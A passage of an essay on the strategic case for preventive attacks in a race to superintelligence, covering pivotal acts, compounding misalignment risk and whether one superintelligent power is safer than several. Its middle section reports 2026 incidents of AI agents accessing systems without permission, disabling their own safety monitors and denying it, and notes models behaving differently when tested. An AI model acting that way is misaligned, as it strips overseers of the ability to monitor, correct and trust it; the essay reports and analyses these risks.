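A leader that only wants safety could still have good reason to worry, because the rival might overtake it, or two superintelligent powers might each be able to disarm the other by striking first. In either case, the leader's independence would be in danger, and a figure of 50% would understate how bad its position was. The loss of a monopoly is therefore not enough to show that a rival's success is disastrous for the leader. Supporters of that claim must also show that the rival would end up ahead or that equality would be unstable.

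A government might also attack to avoid paying to deter a rival forever. Powell quotes President Eisenhower, who worried in 1953 that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". Superintelligence could make defence more expensive if both sides had to keep replacing their systems every few months. But it could also make the leading state rich enough to afford this easily.

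The arguments so far treat a state as if it were one person. Powell shows that a government may choose a war that is bad for its country if winning would improve the government's chance of staying in power. The officials or company executives who controlled the first superintelligence might personally lose a great deal if their monopoly ended, whatever happened to the country.

### How likely is such an attack?

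Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply this theory to AI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a version of which RAND has also published as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Their definition of AGI includes AI that exceeds human performance, so their argument also covers superintelligence. They study the politics of an AGI race and do not try to predict whether AGI will arrive.

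Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, lists four variables used to analyze why a state might attack a rival that is behind: the kind of shift in power the state expects, how well different preventive strategies would work, what they would cost, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. Conflict here includes the rival making excessive demands once it is stronger, as well as starting a war.

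The worked example covers most of this. The expected shift is the fall from p1 to p2, and the cost is c. The effectiveness of a strategy determines whether an attack stops the rival for good or only delays it. The example leaves out hostility, which determines how much the two states have to fight over. The United States does not seriously consider bombing British laboratories, because it does not expect Britain to use new power against it. Relations between the leader and the rival could therefore change the answer even if the AI stayed the same.

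Burdette and Demelash use three scenarios to examine how the pressure to act could lead to war. They conclude that war is unlikely, but that a leading state is more likely to launch a preventive attack to keep its monopoly on AGI than a trailing state is to launch one to prevent that monopoly.

A state that is ahead might attack because it has seen the technology work and may have better means of attack. But the trailing state has more to lose, so it is not obvious which is more likely to attack. Even if the leader is more likely to, the chance may still be very low. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats preventive action as a much more serious danger. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) places that paper at the high end of a literature that varies dramatically on how likely such a conflict is.

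Clark reports that Burdette and Demelash find the odds of attack highest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the changes to be rapid and the first mover's advantages to last. A lasting advantage gives the trailing state a clear reason to attack. The leader's reason is less clear, because it has little to gain by stopping a rival if its advantage would survive the rival's success. The leader has most reason to attack if it expects to be far ahead only while it has a monopoly.

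Slow adoption of AI would lower the risk, because states would have time to catch up and would not feel locked into permanent weakness. Spreading a programme across many hardened data centres with spare capacity would also lower it, because a leader is less tempted to attack if destroying a few sites would not stop its rival.

### Why beliefs matter as much as facts

No government will know p1, p2 or c, so two presidents facing the same rival programme could decide differently. Suppose a war would in fact cost the leader 3 and the other numbers are unchanged. A president who thought the rival's success would cut the country's chance of winning to 50% would attack, while one who thought it would fall to 70% would not.

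Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks this gives AI policy experts a dilemma. If they convince governments that powerful AI will transform the world, they may make preventive attacks more likely. If they say little, governments will be unprepared for it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that expecting an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage drives an all-out race. People who describe superintelligence as a decisive weapon therefore add to the danger they warn about, even if they are wrong about the technology.

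Once the leading state has a superintelligence, its government will have seen what the system can do. But it may still be wrong about how soon the rival will succeed and what the rival will then demand, and the case for a preventive attack depends on those judgments. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or how near the danger is.

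Rendall and colleagues generally doubt that states would fight over AI, but they think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to keep a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They consider this especially likely if it were evident that the rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion, so better evidence would not reassure a government in that position.

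In the 2025 collection from RAND and Perry World House, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger comes from a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, and that a faster, more open race could give states a shared understanding of the risks. That would help to avoid wars that start from a mistake about the other side's progress, but it would not solve the commitment problem, which can lead to war even between governments that agree on the facts. More information about a rival's AI programme makes an attack less likely only if the information is reassuring. Powell gives the example of Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

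Some information is also hard to share. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan and refused to make real compromises. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Fearon explains that Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake because they had no reason to believe mere claims, and revealing its war plans in full might have made the plans useless. A state with superintelligence would have a similar difficulty. To prove that it could break into a rival's military networks, it might have to reveal its method, which the rival would then block. If it kept the method secret, the rival might refuse limits that it would have accepted if it had known how strong the leading state was.

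## Does the danger of a rival losing control justify stopping it?

A leader might want to stop a rival whose government it trusted completely. If a friendly country built a superintelligence and lost control of it, the damage could be as bad as if a hostile one had. This safety argument for prevention has four premises:

1. A superintelligence outside human control could harm everyone, including people in the leading state.
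2. Every further project that reaches superintelligence adds to the chance of this.
3. The leader has made a safe system.
4. Only the leader can prevent the next failure.

### Could one failure harm everyone?

A superintelligence could harm people without hating them. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison of such an AI to the builder of a hydroelectric dam, who floods an anthill despite having nothing against ants. Power and resources would help an AI achieve almost any goal, as would staying switched on, so a misaligned AI might take power and resources from people as a means to something else.

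Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) breaks this worry into six steps. The first is that people will be able to build such systems by 2070, the fifth is that some of them will fully disempower humanity, and the sixth is that this will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it ends or permanently blights humanity's future. In May 2022 Carlsmith put the chance of all six happening by 2070 at more than 10%. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, by 2043 at 50% or more.

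*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that even a misaligned AI far stronger than humanity would not necessarily cause a catastrophe. It might hold back, for example, if it had a long-term stake in what people produce. But the safety argument for stopping a rival holds even if the probability of catastrophe is modest. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and governments go to great lengths to avoid much smaller dangers.

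### Adding up the risk

Suppose three more projects will reach superintelligence after the leader, each with an independent 5% chance of disaster. The chance that all three avoid it is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, so the risk of at least one disaster is about 14%. With 20 such projects, it would be about 64%. Stopping one of the three reduces the risk only to about 10%, so a leader that acts for the sake of safety has to deal with every project, including those of its allies.

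Rendall and colleagues add that the least cautious project may decide the outcome for everyone. If several governments each judge whether a system is safe enough to run, the one that most underestimates the danger will go first. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. Several of the programmes were run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most will presumably never get near superintelligence, but the number could grow as the technology gets cheaper.

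However, the risks may not be independent. Suppose all the projects, including the leader's, train their AI in the same way, and there is a 5% chance that this method has a hidden flaw that ruins every system made with it. Then either all the systems fail or none does, and the combined risk is 5% however many there are. If the leader's system is safe, the flaw doesn't exist, so the rivals' systems will be safe too and attacking them would not prevent a disaster. Real projects will probably share some weaknesses but not others, so three projects with a 5% risk each would have a combined risk between 5% and 14%.

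The leader could also share its safety methods. If these cut each rival's independent risk from 5% to 1%, the combined risk would fall from 14% to about 3%. To reduce the risk as much by force, the leader would need an 80% chance of permanently stopping each project, even ignoring any harm the attacks caused. Rendall and colleagues similarly favour joint safety research because it makes whoever first deploys a superintelligence more likely to know how to align it.

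A leader that shares a method for making a superintelligence obey its makers would also make its rival's system more useful to the rival. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that a fully aligned AGI could give the people who control it far more power than any technology does today, because it pursues human goals. A leader might refuse to share because it would rather its rival had no superintelligence than an obedient one. That fear may be reasonable, but it is a fear of the rival's power, not of the rival losing control. If the leader withholds a working safety method and then attacks because the rival's system is unsafe, it has created much of the danger it uses to justify the attack.

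### Pivotal acts

The best-known version of the safety argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he claims that two years after one group becomes able to destroy the world with AI, five others will be able to as well, because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. He concludes that the first group with a safe system must use it for a "pivotal act", a single action big enough to prevent anyone else from building an unsafe one. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips used for AI. He says he does not advocate this and chose it as a slight overestimate of how powerful the system would have to be.

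Yudkowsky would accept an AI that carried out a pivotal task if its chance of killing more than a billion people were below 50%. This makes sense only because he thinks that almost everyone will otherwise die. Someone who puts the risk from further projects at 14% should reject the same gamble, even if they accept every premise of the safety argument.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that one of the other projects probably will cause it if they keep running. But Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) denies that the first group should therefore attack the others. Critch argues that a company will probably develop other startling abilities on the way to AGI, and that it can demonstrate these to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology.

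Critch also thinks that merely intending a pivotal act does harm. He expects other developers who learn of the plan to fear for their own safety, race harder and take more risks. He also expects the group to feel pressure to use its AI quickly, before competitors can defend themselves. The effect on the risk could be large. If fear of an attack makes three rivals rush, so that each one's risk of losing control rises from 5% to 10%, the chance that at least one does rises from 14% to 27%. The leader would then need nearly a 50% chance of stopping all three to bring the risk back to 14%.

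Critch was writing about companies, and his objection applies differently to states. Racing and fear are probably worse between states, which have armies and remember past conflicts for a long time. But a company that fears a reckless competitor can go to its government, whereas a state has no higher authority to go to. Readers of Critch's post similarly complained that it is no use saying the United Nations should deal with the problem if nobody can persuade it to.

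In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch suggests that many states and companies could each contribute part of the solution. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices uses electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky responded by asking who would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He is right that enforcement would still involve coercion. But rules that many states had agreed to would frighten other states less than one state's secret plan, and enforcement could start before anyone had a superintelligence.

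*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests a gentler approach than either, which is to use AI to produce safety research or to find the arguments most likely to persuade others to slow down or join forces. Yudkowsky thinks nothing so mild would stop a determined developer. But a rival government has a strong interest in listening, because it gains nothing by losing control of its own AI. This makes safety easier to bargain over than power. The rival might still suspect that the warning was a trick to keep it behind. The leader would be more convincing if it disclosed its own failures to the rival and accepted the limits it was asking for.

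The premise that only the leader can prevent the next failure is therefore doubtful, though it could be true in an emergency. Suppose a rival is about to run a system that failed the rival's own safety tests, and the rival has turned down help and refused to delay. If the leader can stop that system without starting a war, the safety argument for doing so is about as strong as it can be.

### Misuse and the vulnerable world

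A rival with perfect control of its AI could still endanger everyone if somebody used that AI to make a terrible weapon. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom imagines a world in which making an atomic bomb took only glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept such a simple method secret for long, and anyone who wanted to destroy a city could have done so.

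Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing what almost everyone abhors, the world can't reliably solve its common problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation here means harm at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population or cutting its economic output by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true.

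A superintelligence could presumably help someone engineer a pathogen, for example, so each state that has such a system gives would-be mass murderers another place to seek help. The chances of misuse combine across states in the same way as the chances of an accident. If each of three states independently has a 5% chance of letting such help reach the wrong person, the chance that at least one of them does is again about 14%.

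But Bostrom worries most here about individuals and small groups. A government normally wants its own population to survive and has good reason to keep pathogens away from terrorists, so the rival is more likely to cause a disaster through theft or careless release than on purpose. The leader could therefore press the rival to guard its AI system better, and both states could make pathogens harder to produce. Bostrom suggests monitoring staff in some biology laboratories and having a few closely watched companies synthesize DNA, instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. These measures would also help if the dangerous advice came from the leader's own AI.

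If the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, disabling one rival would not be nearly enough. Bostrom thinks stabilizing a vulnerable world in general would take far more preventive policing and global governance. The leader would have to police the world indefinitely or help build an institution that did. People would then have to worry about what the police might do with their power.

### Can the leader know that its own system is safe?

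The weakest premise is that the leader has made a safe system. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) calls superhuman general-purpose AI "inherently uncontrollable". If so, the leader's own system already threatens disaster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes the weaker claim that nobody can say with certainty how an AI will act in situations that differ from its training. Testing is also getting harder because, as Rendall and colleagues note, the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result.

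Developers had considerable trouble in 2026 with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all acknowledged that their models had accessed real computer systems without permission during research or testing, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. Three of the companies blamed badly configured test environments, while OpenAI attributed its most serious case to misaligned behaviour. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had disabled or weakened the systems that monitored them, and that one had then denied it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had no satisfying explanation. By May, METR's database contained 44 cases of agents clearly acting against their users' intentions, according to Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making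 decisions without humans*.

The companies were also slow to discover the incidents. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* reports that most of the 19 incidents on OpenAI's public list took place in May or June, but the company identified or published them months later. In one serious case, the AI that was supposed to check an agent's work did not consistently flag what the agent had done. Anthropic missed one of its incidents because it had relied on AI to search its records, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

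None of this proves that a superintelligence would turn on its makers. The agents were mostly trying too hard to complete a task, and the first state to reach superintelligence may have much better methods by then. But a government would need to know what its system was doing before relying on it in a conflict, and a three-month delay in finding out would be too long.

A good record would not prove that the system is safe either. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of going disastrously wrong each time it receives a certain kind of order. It would still have a 37% chance of getting through 100 such orders without trouble. The leader would need about 300 flawless trials to be reasonably sure that the risk was below 1%, and the AI would have to be unable to tell those trials from real orders. Yudkowsky similarly argues that people would not survive a failure on the "first critical try", and so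 could not learn from it.

Evidence that superintelligence is hard to control counts against the leader as well as its rivals. An attack is justified on safety grounds only if the leader's system is much safer than the rival's would be and the leader can't close the gap by sharing what it knows. If China were ahead, it could cite the 2026 incidents as evidence that American companies can't control their AI, but Americans would want to know why China was confident it could control its own.

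Many of those most worried about losing control don't want anyone to reach superintelligence first. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of MIRI consider an American national project that wins control of AI development worldwide. They rate its risk of misuse as low but its risks of war, loss of control and lasting bad government as high, and they prefer an internationally coordinated halt. These ratings are judgments, but they come from people who accept that a rival's misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone.

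### Is it safe to order an AI to disable rivals?

Suppose the leader's system has a 5% chance of causing disaster if people use it only for ordinary work such as medical research. Adding three rival projects at 5% each brings the total risk to about 19%. If the leader orders its system to disable the rivals and it succeeds, their share of the risk disappears. But if giving that order raises the risk from the leader's system above 19%, everyone is worse off, even before counting the risk of war.

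Ordering an AI to disable a rival's programme might well raise the risk of losing control of that AI. If the programme were well defended, the AI would have to break into protected networks, hide its actions, and keep going while people tried to shut it down. A misaligned AI would need the same abilities to escape its makers. The order would also give it permission to use them, and its operators might not be able to tell an attack they had authorized from one they hadn't. Yudkowsky compares a system that can carry out a pivotal act to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its safeguards keep working. Critch warns that the AI could be deceptive or misaligned in ways that people don't understand, and he thinks it risky to let it even recommend such an attack.

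If the AI succeeded, it would also have removed the only systems that might have restrained it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* treats humanity as in a weaker position with a single superintelligence than with several that must compete for what people produce.

The leader could reduce these dangers by having people plan and carry out the attack, with help from narrower AI that can't act on its own, but it would then give up much of the advantage of superintelligence. If it used the superintelligence instead, it would face another problem. A careful developer would probably have trained its AI to refuse to break into other people's computers. The leader would have to remove that refusal before ordering the attack, so it would be using a different system from the one it had tested for safety.

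## Is one superintelligent power safer than several?

The world will have one superintelligent power if the leader stops every rival for good, and at least two if it lets them finish. If we assume that each government keeps control of its own AI, which sets aside the worry about misalignment, then which outcome is safer depends on what governments would do to each other and to their own people.

### What one power could prevent

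Two superintelligent powers would each have to worry about what the other might develop next. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner expects AI to compress a century of military progress into less than ten years, with new weapons repeatedly upsetting deterrence. One side might find that it could disarm the other, and know that the chance would last only a few months.

Small risks of war add up. Suppose new weapons upset the balance between rival powers ten times a year, and each time there is a 2% chance that one of them strikes. The chance of war is then 18% in the first year and 87% over ten years. These numbers are invented, and the risk would be much lower if new defences kept pace with new weapons. But a single power would have no equal to fear, so it would avoid this danger.

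A single power could also enforce limits on everyone else, such as a ban on designing pathogens, though nobody could enforce limits on it. Aschenbrenner doubts that rivals could do this by treaty. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of weapons, so secretly building more would have gained either side little. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, cheating on a treaty could let one state overpower the rest. But Fearon's arguments about nuclear deterrence give good reason to doubt that such a short lead would be decisive.

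### Aschenbrenner's case for a democratic lead

Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to lead in superintelligence. He starts from the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power.

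He then argues that China could have that lead. In the previous decade it had built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and he thought it could easily steal American algorithms or model weights. He warns that a dictator with superintelligence might conquer other countries and would be very hard to remove at home, so America and its allies would risk everything by losing the race.

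He also thinks the United States needs to win by a wide margin. If it led by only two months, he expects it would rush through the intelligence explosion without checking that its AI is safe, whereas a two-year lead would let it pause for six months or spend much of its computing power on safety research. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with China and not to interfere in China's affairs, in return for limits on China's AI.

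The deal is the weakest step, because it has the same commitment problem as a rising rival's promises. Aschenbrenner expects China to accept anyway, because it would know it had lost. But his main argument is that nobody should have to depend on the good behaviour of a dictator who has superintelligence. His deal would make China's leaders depend on the good behaviour of an American president who has it, and he admits that anyone with this power will feel a "terrible temptation" to use it to crush opposition.

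The promise not to interfere would also leave the Chinese government in place. AI well short of superintelligence may allow very thorough surveillance, so the deal might protect other countries from that government but do little for its own citizens.

### Amodei's version, and Bauschard's objection

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shares part of this view. In September 2026 he proposed that democracies slow AI development to let safety work keep up, but only as far as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) allows. His reason, quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), is that he expects the Chinese projects to run misalignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing. Even if the projects escaped those risks, he argues, they would "be in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Anthropic's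 *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* similarly identifies the CCP as the regime most able to use advanced AI "to cement authoritarianism".

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long. Like Fearon, he points out that drones require factories and trained units as well as clever AI. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, likewise argues that people misread what China can do when they fear it would win if the United States slowed down.

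Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while treating Chinese AI as a weapon that China would control. This criticism is a little unfair, because Amodei presents loss of control and Chinese domination as two separate ways a Chinese lead could end badly. The point about drones is better, but it may not be reassuring. China is very good at building factories and power stations, so if turning AI into military power depends on those, the same lead in AI might give China a greater advantage than it would give the United States.

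Amodei's argument has a bigger gap for a leading state deciding whether to stop its rival, because it concerns a China that is ahead, not one that has caught up. It supports staying level with China or ahead of it, but not keeping China from superintelligence for good, and Amodei doesn't seem to want that. Kumari (2026) writes in *AI slow down* that Amodei's plan ends in global coordination.

Many of the people who warn about China also sell AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes American technology companies using the supposed race to argue for looser regulation and military contracts. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. He was defending a technology that is very useful to a police state. The warnings about China may still be true, but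 this commercial interest is a good reason to ask for the demonstration Bauschard wants.

### Could a dictatorship become permanent?

Past dictatorships have ended through coups, revolts, defeat in war or quarrels over who should rule next. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could remove nearly all the threats to a dictator's rule, because robot police would not change sides and AI could judge every citizen's loyalty with near-perfect lie detection. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, add that AI might solve the "dictator's dilemma", in which a dictator makes bad decisions because subordinates often tell him what he wants to hear. An honest AI adviser could tell him the truth without competing for his job.

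Foreign countries would then be among the few remaining threats. They can shelter exiles, show people a different way to live, and grow richer or stronger than the dictatorship. A dictator who ruled the only superintelligent power would not have to worry about them either. This makes a monopoly in the wrong hands the worst outcome, but it doesn't settle whether a leading state that is now a democracy should want one.

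Suppose any government with superintelligence has a 20% chance of becoming a permanent dictatorship. With only one such power, there is a 20% chance that no superintelligent state is free. With two, if their risks are independent, there is a 36% chance that at least one becomes a dictatorship but only a 4% chance that both do. On these assumptions, having several powers makes it more likely that at least one stays free.

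China, however, is already authoritarian. If it is certain to stay so, the chance that both it and the United States are dictatorships is 20%, the same as the chance that the United States becomes one as the only superintelligent power. Adding China therefore adds a dictatorship without making it less likely that every superintelligent power is one. On these figures, an American monopoly looks better, unless having a monopoly makes the United States more likely to become a dictatorship.

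### From a monopoly abroad to a monopoly at home

A ruler needs soldiers who will fire when told to, officials who will carry out his orders, and workers whose labor pays for it all. If enough of them refuse, he loses power. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow failed partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let people seize power without the cooperation of soldiers and officials, even in an established democracy. A head of government might replace them with AI that obeys him personally, even when his orders are illegal. Someone at an AI company might train a secret loyalty into a system that the armed forces later adopt. Or a few people with sole use of the most capable AI could have it plan a takeover, break into military networks or design weapons that the rest of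 the state couldn't match.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a system that could defeat the armed forces of China could presumably defeat those of the United States. The company, project leader or security agency that controlled it would therefore have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country. They think the AI would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, as a good soldier does when refusing an illegal order. They doubt that people working fast and in secret would succeed in building such an AI, and they conclude that even an American victory in a race for superintelligence would probably not preserve liberal democracy.

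Superintelligence with enough robots could patrol streets, read letters and collect taxes, work for which a president who wanted to rule by force would otherwise need thousands of willing people. Atomic bombs can't do that work, so the fact that the United States remained a democracy while it had the only ones, from 1945 to 1949, doesn't show that a country with the only superintelligence would remain one.

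A better reply is that the danger depends on how many people control the AI within a country, not on how many countries have it. The United States could have the world's only superintelligence and still require the agreement of Congress, the courts and several agencies before anyone used it against people at home. Conversely, if two states had superintelligence, there might be a coup in each. Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore applies more to secret, hurried projects than to monopoly itself.

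But the leading state would struggle to keep a monopoly without also concentrating power at home. To prevent theft, it would let as few people as possible near the system. To make sure that nobody else was building one, it would have to watch data centres and researchers around the world, and probably at home too. It would also have an AI trained to attack foreign networks when ordered. All this would help someone planning a coup. However, a state with no rival would lose the usual excuse for secrecy and haste. If it then opened up its project, a monopoly might even make a coup less likely.

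Amodei wants laws that limit how democracies use AI on their own people. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports on his January 2026 essay, which rules out AI-powered mass surveillance of a democracy's own people and propaganda aimed at them. He suggests new legislation or even a constitutional amendment. He also worries about too few "fingers on the button", because a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's help. But he accepts using the same tools against autocracies, and wants democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade" them from within. A government that followed his advice would have the tools for mass surveillance, and only the law would stop it from using them on its own citizens. The law has often been enough, but it has always relied on people to enforce it, and AI might replace some of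 them.

### RAND's eight futures

Pavel and colleagues, writing for RAND, describe eight possible results of developing AGI, sorted by whether one actor or several lead development and by who gains power. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 26 people, mostly AI experts.

| Result | Several developers | One developer |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads*: many countries build AGI, but America and its allies adopt it faster and restrict access to chips | *The New '90s*: the American government controls AGI, and others are more than a year behind |
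| Its adversaries gain | *Cold War 2*: America and China have roughly equal AGI and compete everywhere | *Authoritarian Advantage*: AGI suits central control, and China spreads its influence while America struggles with unrest |
| Both lose power | *The Wild Frontier*: AGI is cheap, and companies, criminals and small states all use it | *The AGI Coup*: AI systems work together to escape human control |
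| Development stops | *The Corked Bottle*: a serious accident leads to a treaty, which both powers quietly break | *Mushroom Cloud Computing*: China takes drastic action, perhaps over Taiwan, because it fears falling behind for good |

Centralisation changes what can go wrong, but it does not by itself make the future safe or unsafe, since each column contains a result that Americans might welcome and several that they would dread. With one developer, much depends on who it is and whether it controls its AI, while with many, the danger comes from the spread of AGI and rivalry between developers. Someone who most fears a global dictatorship might prefer the left-hand column, while someone more afraid of terrorists with AGI might prefer the right.

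The exercise can't show which column is better on average, because Pavel and colleagues chose the scenarios for their impact and do not say how likely each one is. Nobody has reliable odds for them, since the effect of AGI on competition between the United States and China has had "comparatively less rigorous attention" than the technology itself, according to CNAS. Pavel and colleagues also judge the results from the American side. *Cold War 2* counts as a gain for America's adversaries because America loses its edge, but someone in Brazil might see two equal powers as a fairly good result.

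The eight scenarios by Pavel and colleagues also leave out the most important objection to monopoly, which is Katzke and Futerman's fear that after an American victory, a small group of Americans could use AGI to take over the United States. In *The New '90s*, they assume that policymakers find ways to govern AGI properly and that it does not undermine the legitimacy of the state. In *The AGI Coup*, AI systems carry out the coup.

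### What several powers would protect

Aschenbrenner himself makes part of the case for several powers. He says he believes in freedom and democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and he puts his faith in experiment, competition and the correction of errors. People will soon have to decide, for example, how far parents may alter their children's genes and whether an AI can have rights. If several powers answer differently, each can see how the others' choices turn out and copy what works. A single power could allow the same variety, but it could also end it whenever it chose.

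A single power's mistakes would also affect everyone. For example, it might give the whole world a new medicine that turns out 20 years later to cause infertility. If there were several powers, at least one might refuse the medicine or test it for longer.

Rival powers can also restrain each other's abuses, though history suggests they do this badly. During the Cold War, neither superpower could free the other's citizens, and both supported dictators elsewhere. Smaller countries did gain some room to bargain because they could threaten to change sides, which they couldn't do under a single power. But as Kumari points out, the rest of the world may have little say in AI even if two powers are leading its development.

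These arguments support having a few superintelligent powers, not an unlimited number. Hardly anyone who favors variety would want North Korea to have a superintelligence, let alone every company that could afford the chips. *The Wild Frontier* is a world with plenty of variety, but its governments can't cope with all the disruption at once.

### Would its supporters accept a Chinese monopoly?

A Chinese monopoly on superintelligence would also prevent an arms race between superintelligences and let China ban dangerous work everywhere. Anyone who finds that monopoly unacceptable must believe that these benefits matter less than who is in charge. Some people would accept an enemy's rule to avoid a catastrophe. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton on the risk that the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis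 than to risk ending humanity, though Katzke and Futerman do not go that far themselves.

Aschenbrenner's argument about safety also applies to China. If a two-year lead would give the United States time to be careful, it would do the same for China. By that reasoning, an American government that trailed by two years ought to slow down so that China would not feel pressed. Aschenbrenner seems very unlikely to recommend this. His reason would have to be that he doesn't trust China's government with superintelligence, however carefully it builds it.

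Someone who cares above all about having at least one free superintelligent state can consistently want America to stop China and object if China stops America. In the earlier example, a Chinese monopoly would guarantee that no such state existed, while American success would reduce the chance of having none to 20%.

But the Chinese government could offer its own version, pointing out that the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, that each new president can abandon the last one's promises, and that private companies build America's most powerful AI. Many Americans would answer that their courts, elections and free press keep a president in check, but superintelligence might weaken those checks. The more power the AI gives whoever controls it, the less a foreigner can rely on the difference between a democracy and a dictatorship.

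Supporters of several superintelligent powers face an easier test of consistency. If they would let China catch up with America, they should also want America to catch up with China, and they can readily accept both. It is harder for them to say whether they would accept the extra risk of war in both cases.

People who did not know which country they would live in could more fairly compare a world with one superintelligent power to a world with two. Suppose they rate life in the country with the monopoly at 1 and life under a foreign monopoly at 0. With an even chance of each, a monopoly is worth 0.5. If they rate peace between two powers at 0.8 and war at 0, a world with two powers is worth more than 0.5, and they should prefer it, as long as the chance of war is below 37.5%.

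### Would a temporary or shared monopoly be better?

The leader might plan to keep its monopoly only until it had made superintelligence safe and agreed on some rules. This would meet most of the objections about values and mistakes if the monopoly actually ended. American dominance in the 1990s faded because other countries grew, and no president had to give it up. But if the leader kept its monopoly on superintelligence by stopping its rivals, the monopoly would end only when the leader chose to end it, and its officials could always find a reason to wait another year.

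A leader that did nothing to stop its rivals would also have a temporary monopoly, and it would end without anyone having to keep a promise. The leader could use the months before they caught up for safety research and for defences against pathogens and cyberattacks. So the benefits of a short monopoly are a reason to have a lead and use it well, but they do not by themselves justify an attack to extend it. However, a few months may be too short for this work.

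Aschenbrenner and Amodei both speak of an alliance of democracies. Whether that is safer than a single state depends on who can veto the system's use. If the data centres are all American and the allies only have access, the United States can cut them off, so it still has the monopoly. If no one can use the system for war or policing without the consent of several governments, a coup in one of them is much less dangerous. But spies would then have more governments to steal secrets from, and the governments might take too long to agree in an emergency.

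The allies have some power over the United States at present. Pavel and colleagues point out that it does not control the supply of advanced chips on its own, so it can't keep them from China without help from countries such as Japan and South Korea. In *The New '90s*, however, they assume that the United States relies far less on other countries. A superintelligence that helped the United States make all its own chips would take away the allies' best means of pressure. The allies would need to have their veto built into the system while the United States still needed them.

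Even an alliance with real vetoes would leave out China and its 1.4 billion people. Beijing would see it as much like an American monopoly, and no less of a threat. The alliance would have to admit China to remove that fear, as some proposals for joint projects would do.

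## What means could the leader use, and would they work?

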